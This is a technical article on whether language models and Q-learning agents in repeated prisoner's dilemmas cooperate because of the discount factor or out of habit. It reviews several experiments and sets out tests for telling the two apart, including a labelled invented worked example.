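| Game | People | Average of models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
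| One round, known | 10% | 16% | 22% | 13% | 38% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, δ = 0 | 9% | 33% | 31% | 3% | 100% | 63% | 3% | 0% |
| Two rounds, known | 10% | 21% | 38% | 25% | 25% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| Random, δ = 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 48% | 23% | 100% | 65% | 9% | 2% |
| Four rounds, known | 21% | 24% | 47% | 21% | 31% | 41% | 3% | 2% |
| Random, δ = 0.75 | 38% | 38% | 37% | 14% | 99% | 66% | 4% | 1% |

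The models' average cooperation rate barely changed with δ, while the human rate rose from 9% to 38%, so the match between the two at δ = 0.75 is a coincidence. The models' average also combines Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which almost always cooperated under random endings, with o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which almost never did.

A random ending with δ = 0 is the same game as one known round, and people treated the two alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 100% of the time with the random ending and 38% with one known round. Each figure comes from only 32 decisions, but the gap is too large to be chance. Something in the description of the random ending, rather than the prospect of another round, apparently made this model cooperate more.

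o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did defect in single rounds, as theory recommends for a selfish player. But they kept defecting at δ = 0.75, which is above both the equilibrium threshold (0.54) and the risk-dominance threshold (0.67). Judged on single rounds alone, they would look like careful strategists.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Stated future | Actual length | Partners | Effect of a longer future |
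|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | δ = 0.25, 0.75, 0.9 | Random, up to 30 rounds | Mostly simple programs at the start | Large rise for Gemini 2.5 Flash, none for GPT-4o mini |
| Tewolde and colleagues | δ = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | Always 15 rounds | Language models | No rise |
| *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | γ = 0.1, 0.5, 0.99 | Four decisions per donor | A new model each time | Rise for most models |
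| Zheng and colleagues | δ = 0, 0.5, 0.75 | Random | Language models | Little change on average |

The range of δ tested explains part of the disagreement. Both experiments that found a clear response included a δ too low to sustain cooperation, and CoopEval did not. But a wide range doesn't guarantee a response. Zheng and colleagues tested values down to δ = 0 and still found little response, and GPT-4o mini kept cooperating at δ = 0.25.

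Generous payoffs would also make cooperation vary little with δ, since cooperating would be clearly worthwhile at every δ tested. This may explain why a 10% and a 25% chance of ending produced similar results in the tournaments. The explanation fits CoopEval less well, because its δ of 0.7 is only just above the risk-dominance threshold of 0.67, and people would be much more hesitant to cooperate there.

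Habits learned from human writing fit more of the results. A model may have learned that players cooperate in repeated games and defect in single rounds, without learning to calculate when to switch between the two. That would explain why cooperation among CoopEval's models rose from 10% in a single round to around 80% at every δ. It could even explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's results, if the model treats a game with a 75% chance of ending as a single round.

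Changing the payoffs would help show whether a model cooperates out of habit or by calculation. In the tournament game, raising P from 1 to 2.5 would raise the equilibrium threshold for δ from 0.5 to 0.8. At δ = 0.75, a model that calculates should then cooperate much less, while one that responds only to the game being repeated should cooperate as much as before. Payne and Alloui-Cros, Tewolde and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues each used a single set of payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, so their results fit either explanation.

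### What reasoning adds

The evidence on reasoning looks contradictory. Reasoning models responded most to the discount factor (δ) in the gossip experiment, yet o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected at every δ. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash earned 1.77 points a round at δ = 0.8 both with and without reasoning, and neither version's earnings rose steadily with δ.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *SODE*. They read the reasoning that Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, produced in 30-round games with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The model often assumed that its opponent would cooperate with some probability p. Cooperating then earns 3p, and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. The arithmetic is correct for one round but leaves out what the opponent might do in later rounds.

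The researchers then added a one-sentence reminder to the prompt that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. The model had already cooperated more with generous opponents, which kept cooperation going, than with extortionate ones, which took the larger share of the rewards. With the reminder, this gap grew from 53 percentage points to 80. The reminder did not help Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model that answers without extended reasoning. It still cooperated slightly more with the extortionate opponents.

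More reasoning can therefore make a model either more or less responsive to the future, depending on whether the reasoning covers later rounds. The agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* had the goal of maximising their long-term payoff and regularly reflected on how to achieve it, which may be why the reasoning models considered the discount factor. The models also differed in age and developer, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of reasoning effort. A fair test would run one model at different levels of reasoning effort for each of several values of δ, and keep everything else the same.

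### Forecasting with a stated horizon

The newest models named in these horizon experiments, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025. Even a paper published in November 2026, *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), used Gemma 3 12B, from 2025. It stated a 70% chance of another round but ran every game for 30 rounds and never varied that figure, so its results cannot show how the stated probability affects the model. Forecasts for models released in the second half of 2026 should therefore be cautious, particularly because moving from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.5 Flash raised cooperation by 22 to 30 points in the same tournaments.

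In the worked example with T = 60, R = 45, P = 25 and S = 15, the forecast cooperation rate for experienced people was 62% at δ = 0.7 and about 80% at δ = 0.9. CoopEval's models cooperated in 86% of rounds at δ = 0.7 and 84% at δ = 0.9, in a game where cooperating was riskier. About 85% is a reasonable forecast at both values for similar models with a fixed partner and no further training on repeated games.

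At δ = 0.5, the human forecast of 25% cannot replace a trial with the model itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly cooperated at δ = 0.75 and almost always defected at 0.25, but the tournaments tested no values in between. In the rerun of Dal Bó's experiment, cooperation rates at δ = 0.5 ranged from 2% for DeepSeek-R1 to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the choice of model mattered far more than the stated chance of another round.

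## Testing whether cooperation depends on the future

Two trained agents may cooperate because each would punish a defection, because both cooperate whatever happens, or because learning left them with mistaken estimates. Their cooperation rates can be the same in all three cases. Four tests help distinguish these causes for any agents that learn from reward, and a fifth applies to agents that read a prompt.

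### Retraining with less future

The first test is to change the effective discount factor and train new agents from scratch. In the worked example with T = 60, R = 45, P = 25 and S = 15, the equilibrium threshold is 0.43, the risk-dominance threshold is 0.56, and win-stay, lose-shift requires 0.75. Training at discount factors of 0, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.9 covers both sides of each threshold.

If cooperation depends on the threat of punishment, it should disappear at 0 and 0.35 and become common only at higher values. It need not appear exactly at a threshold, because Q-learning agents need a smaller basin than people do. If agents still cooperate at 0, the cause is either a learning error or, in a language model, a habit that training has not yet removed. Longer training at 0 should weaken a habit, but a learning error can persist.

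As with the pricing agents, lowering γ also speeds up learning unless the learning rate α is reduced to keep α(1 − γ) constant. Here, that means cutting α from 0.15 at γ = 0.9 to 0.015 at γ = 0. But a low learning rate can itself reduce cooperation. In four games that favour cooperation, Kasberger and colleagues found that about 70% of agents always defected at α = 0.05, compared with about 20% at higher rates. It is therefore safer to test low values of γ with both the original and the adjusted learning rate.

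The test also needs many runs. In the same experiments, with R = 40 and δ = 0.95, cooperation had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across runs. The average therefore has a standard error of about 10 points with 20 runs and about 5 points with 100.

More cooperation at higher γ does not show that agents retaliate. At R = 48, win-shift, lose-shift also became more common when δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, although this strategy does not punish anyone.

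### Forcing one defection

The developer tests for retaliation directly by switching off learning and exploration, making one agent defect once, and then letting both agents follow their strategies. The developer compares this pair with an undisturbed copy started from the same point, and records the partner's next move, the number of rounds until both cooperate again, and the change in the defecting agent's discounted total payoff. Calvano and colleagues used the same approach, with a price cut as the defection.

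Punishment supports cooperation if the partner responds to a defection by defecting when it would otherwise have cooperated, and the agent that defected first ends up with less than if it had cooperated. With the payoffs above and γ = 0.9, an agent that defects against win-stay, lose-shift gains 15 points now and loses 20 in the next round. After discounting, the later loss is worth 18 points, so the agent loses 3 points overall. Against a partner that cooperates regardless of what the agent does, the same defection gains 15 points with no later loss.

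The undisturbed copy matters most for agents that alternate. If one of two agents using win-shift, lose-shift defects when it was due to cooperate, its partner defects in the next round, just as it does in the undisturbed copy. Without the copy, the partner's defection could be mistaken for punishment.

Forcing a single defection shows only part of a strategy, since some agents forgive one defection but punish two in a row. The developer should also force two and three consecutive defections. Language models' replies vary, so the developer should repeat each version of the test many times with them. Even if the agents clearly punish defection, this does not prove that they learned to cooperate because of that punishment.

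### Changing the partner

Pairing an agent with new partners reveals behaviour that never appears when two agents cooperate with each other. The table shows the moves of an agent that remembers one round and starts as if both players had just cooperated. In the last column, the developer forces the agent to defect once against the unconditional cooperator.

| Agent's strategy | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | After one forced defection against always cooperate |
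|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates once | Cooperates | Returns to cooperation |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates once | Cooperates | Keeps defecting |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperates every other round | Cooperates | Keeps defecting |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | Cooperates every other round | Defects | Keeps defecting |
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Returns to cooperation |
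| Always defect | Defects | Defects | Keeps defecting |

An agent that cooperates with a cooperating partner but stops cooperating with a defecting one is cooperating conditionally, which it must do to carry out a threat to punish defection. If it keeps cooperating with both partners, that suggests it cooperates out of habit.

The developer should also pair agents from different training runs. If agents that cooperated with their original partners fail to cooperate with each other, their cooperation probably relied on details that each pair learned together. But such a failure is hard to interpret, because an unfamiliar partner can lead an agent into situations it rarely met in training. Its moves there may reflect the values it was initialized with instead of anything it learned.

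### Identifying the strategies

A developer can read the strategy of a Q-learning agent with one round of memory by looking up its preferred action in each of the four situations in its table. The developer also needs to record which situation the pair ended training in, because two grim-trigger agents that ended in mutual defection will never cooperate. With two rounds of memory, an agent has 16 situations and 65,536 possible strategies, too many to sort by hand.

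Strategy frequency estimation, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in their 2011 experiment, infers strategies from moves instead. The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them, apart from random mistakes. In every round, the player makes the prescribed move with probability σ. If m of a player's n moves match a strategy, the probability of those moves under that strategy is

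σ^m × (1 − σ)^(n − m)

Suppose nine of an agent's ten moves match tit-for-tat and six match always defect. At σ = 0.9, the moves are 9³ = 729 times as likely under tit-for-tat. To estimate the share φ of players using each strategy, the method chooses the shares and σ that maximise

sum over players of ln[sum over strategies of φ × σ^m × (1 − σ)^(n − m)]

The method works only if the agents' moves distinguish their strategies. An agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat both cooperate in every round when they play each other, and trained agents make no mistakes that would reveal the difference. Kasberger and colleagues therefore had each pair play 50 rounds, forced one agent to deviate three times, and used only the other agent's moves for the estimate.

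The main assumption is that the list contains the strategies in use. Kasberger and colleagues tested this by limiting the list to strategies that people use. For R = 48 and δ = 0.95, the estimate of σ fell from 0.99 to 0.65, where 0.5 means the strategies fit no better than coin tosses. Even their full list of 25 strategies caused some errors. With R = 32 and δ = 0.9, the estimated share of agents that always defect was 80%, but the share in the agents' tables was 67.5%.

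A large share of agents playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift would be evidence that the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation. A large share playing unconditional cooperation would suggest habit, and a large share playing win-shift, lose-shift would suggest a learning error. The shares do not show how the agents came to use these strategies. The method also assumes that agents follow fixed rules, so it suits language models poorly. If an agent cooperates 55% of the time after cooperation and 45% after defection, measuring those probabilities directly is better.

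### Rewording the game for a language model

A language model may cooperate under one wording of a game and defect under another. In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this in ten-round dilemmas with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. They varied three parts of the prompt and ran 30 games with each version:

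- **The persona**, which described a strategic player trying to maximise its long-term payoff, appeared as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.
- **The game description** used standard terms, moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or the language of risk.
- **The history of play** appeared as a table or in sentences, with or without summary statistics.

Cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.2 was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted persona than with the paragraph version. The same change shifted cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

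*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, an October follow-up by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), reports the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Changing the persona's format | Changing the game description | Changing the history's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75 | 19 | 6 |
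| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 3 | 3* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 9* | 14* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 9 | 1* |

In the follow-up, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the paragraph, 23% with the list and 97% with the table. The list and the table used almost the same words, so the layout probably caused most of the difference between them.

The prompt gave the number of rounds, so the models could tell which was the last. No later round could make cooperation worthwhile there, yet their 98% cooperation rate means they cooperated in more than 80% of last rounds, even if all their defections came then. In the experiments by Embrey and colleagues, experienced people cooperated in only 3–4% of last rounds. Habit is a more likely explanation for GPT-5.2's cooperation than the threat of punishment.

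Testing a model only against its copy can hide large differences. Copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated with each other at nearly the same rate with the paragraph as with the table, but against four simple programs the model's cooperation rates differed by an average of 59 percentage points. In the May results, the model earned 2.00 more points a round against an unconditional cooperator with the table than with the paragraph. This gain equals T minus R, so with the table the model must have defected in practically every round, including the first.

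Yet with the same table, it usually cooperated with its copy in the first round, before either had seen the other's move. Something besides the partner's behaviour must have differed between the two set-ups. A developer who changes the partner should therefore keep the rest of the prompt identical.

To test for the shadow of the future, the developer should run every wording of the game at both a low and a high δ. Some wordings should use neutral action labels, such as A and B, with their meanings swapped in half the games. If cooperation depends on the future, it should rise with δ under every wording, even if its level differs between wordings. If the wording changes cooperation a lot and δ barely affects it, habit is the more likely cause. This test cannot prove that a model calculates future payoffs, because the model may have learned a general habit of cooperating more when a prompt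 mentions a long game.

Ye and colleagues recommend stating the claim, and how much variation it can tolerate, before looking at the results. For example, the claim might be that cooperation rises by at least 20 points between δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9. They would call it "implementation-sensitive" if it held for paragraphs but not for lists, and "scope-limited" if it held only under some meaningful condition, such as certain payoffs. The other two possible verdicts are "robust" and "inconclusive".

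### Checking what the players knew

An experiment can also go wrong because its description does not match the game the models played. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, March 2026) described a repeated dilemma that lasted a random number of rounds, from 7 to 15, and said the players knew the upper limit. If players know the limit, reasoning backwards from round 15 leads them to defect in every round, so the models' frequent cooperation looked like a departure from theory.

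The researchers corrected the description in a later version. Every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds, and the prompts gave the current round number but no information about when the game would end. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if players think another round is likely enough, so the researchers withdrew the comparison with theory.

The corrected version also revealed that some models had used up their limit of 1,024 tokens before answering, and that the software had recorded their empty replies as defection. Empty replies made up 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. Recorded cooperation across all models fell to 76% as the games went on, but among actual replies it stayed between 89% and 95%. A reader could have mistaken the recorded fall for cooperation unravelling near the end of the games.

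Ye and colleagues also counted a reply as defection if the software could not read it after one retry. A developer should save every prompt and raw reply, report missing moves separately from defections, and check the saved prompts for what each player was told about the game's length.

### A worked example

All the results in this example are invented. A developer trains 40 pairs of Q-learning agents with one round of memory on the game with T = 60, R = 45, P = 25 and S = 15. At γ = 0.9, they cooperate in 50% of rounds on average. At least three patterns could produce that figure:

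| Pattern | Cooperation in each run | Both cooperate | Both defect | Moves differ | Average points a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 35 |
| Half the runs cooperate fully, half defect fully | 100% or 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 35 |
| Random play | About 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 36.25 |

The first two patterns have the same average, so the developer has to look at individual runs. The spread across runs gives a quick indication of which pattern occurred. At δ = 0.95, the agents trained by Kasberger and colleagues cooperated at similar average rates with R = 40 and R = 48, but the standard deviation was 47 percentage points with R = 40 and 26 with R = 48. The larger spread again suggests runs near 0% or 100% cooperation, whereas with R = 48 many agents alternated.

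In the invented example, 18 pairs always cooperate, 18 always defect and four alternate. The developer then runs the tests:

1. **Retraining.** Cooperation is 0% at γ = 0 and 0.35, 2% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.65, with both the original and the adjusted learning rates. It therefore depends on the future in some way.
2. **Forced defection.** In 11 of the 18 cooperative pairs, both agents defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, which costs the agent that defected 3 points. In four pairs, the agents take turns defecting, which costs it about 63 points. In the other three, the partner keeps cooperating and the defection gains 15. It also gains 15 in the alternating pairs, where the undisturbed copies show no extra punishment.
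3. **New partners.** Against always defect, agents from the group of 11 cooperate every other round, those from the group of four cooperate once, and those from the group of three always cooperate. Agents from all 18 pairs keep cooperating when the developer mixes them across runs.
4. **Strategies.** The value tables confirm 11 pairs using win-stay, lose-shift, four using tit-for-tat and three cooperating unconditionally. The four alternating pairs use win-shift, lose-shift.

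These agents do not read a prompt, so the wording test does not apply to them. Retaliation protects cooperation in 15 of the 40 runs, and those runs account for 37.5 of the 50 percentage points. Unconditional cooperation accounts for another 7.5 points and alternation for the remaining 5.

The developer can conclude that the threat of punishment sustains cooperation in three quarters of the cooperating pairs at γ = 0.9. For most of those pairs, however, the threat is barely strong enough. Against win-stay, lose-shift, a single defection would increase an agent's discounted return at any γ below 0.75.
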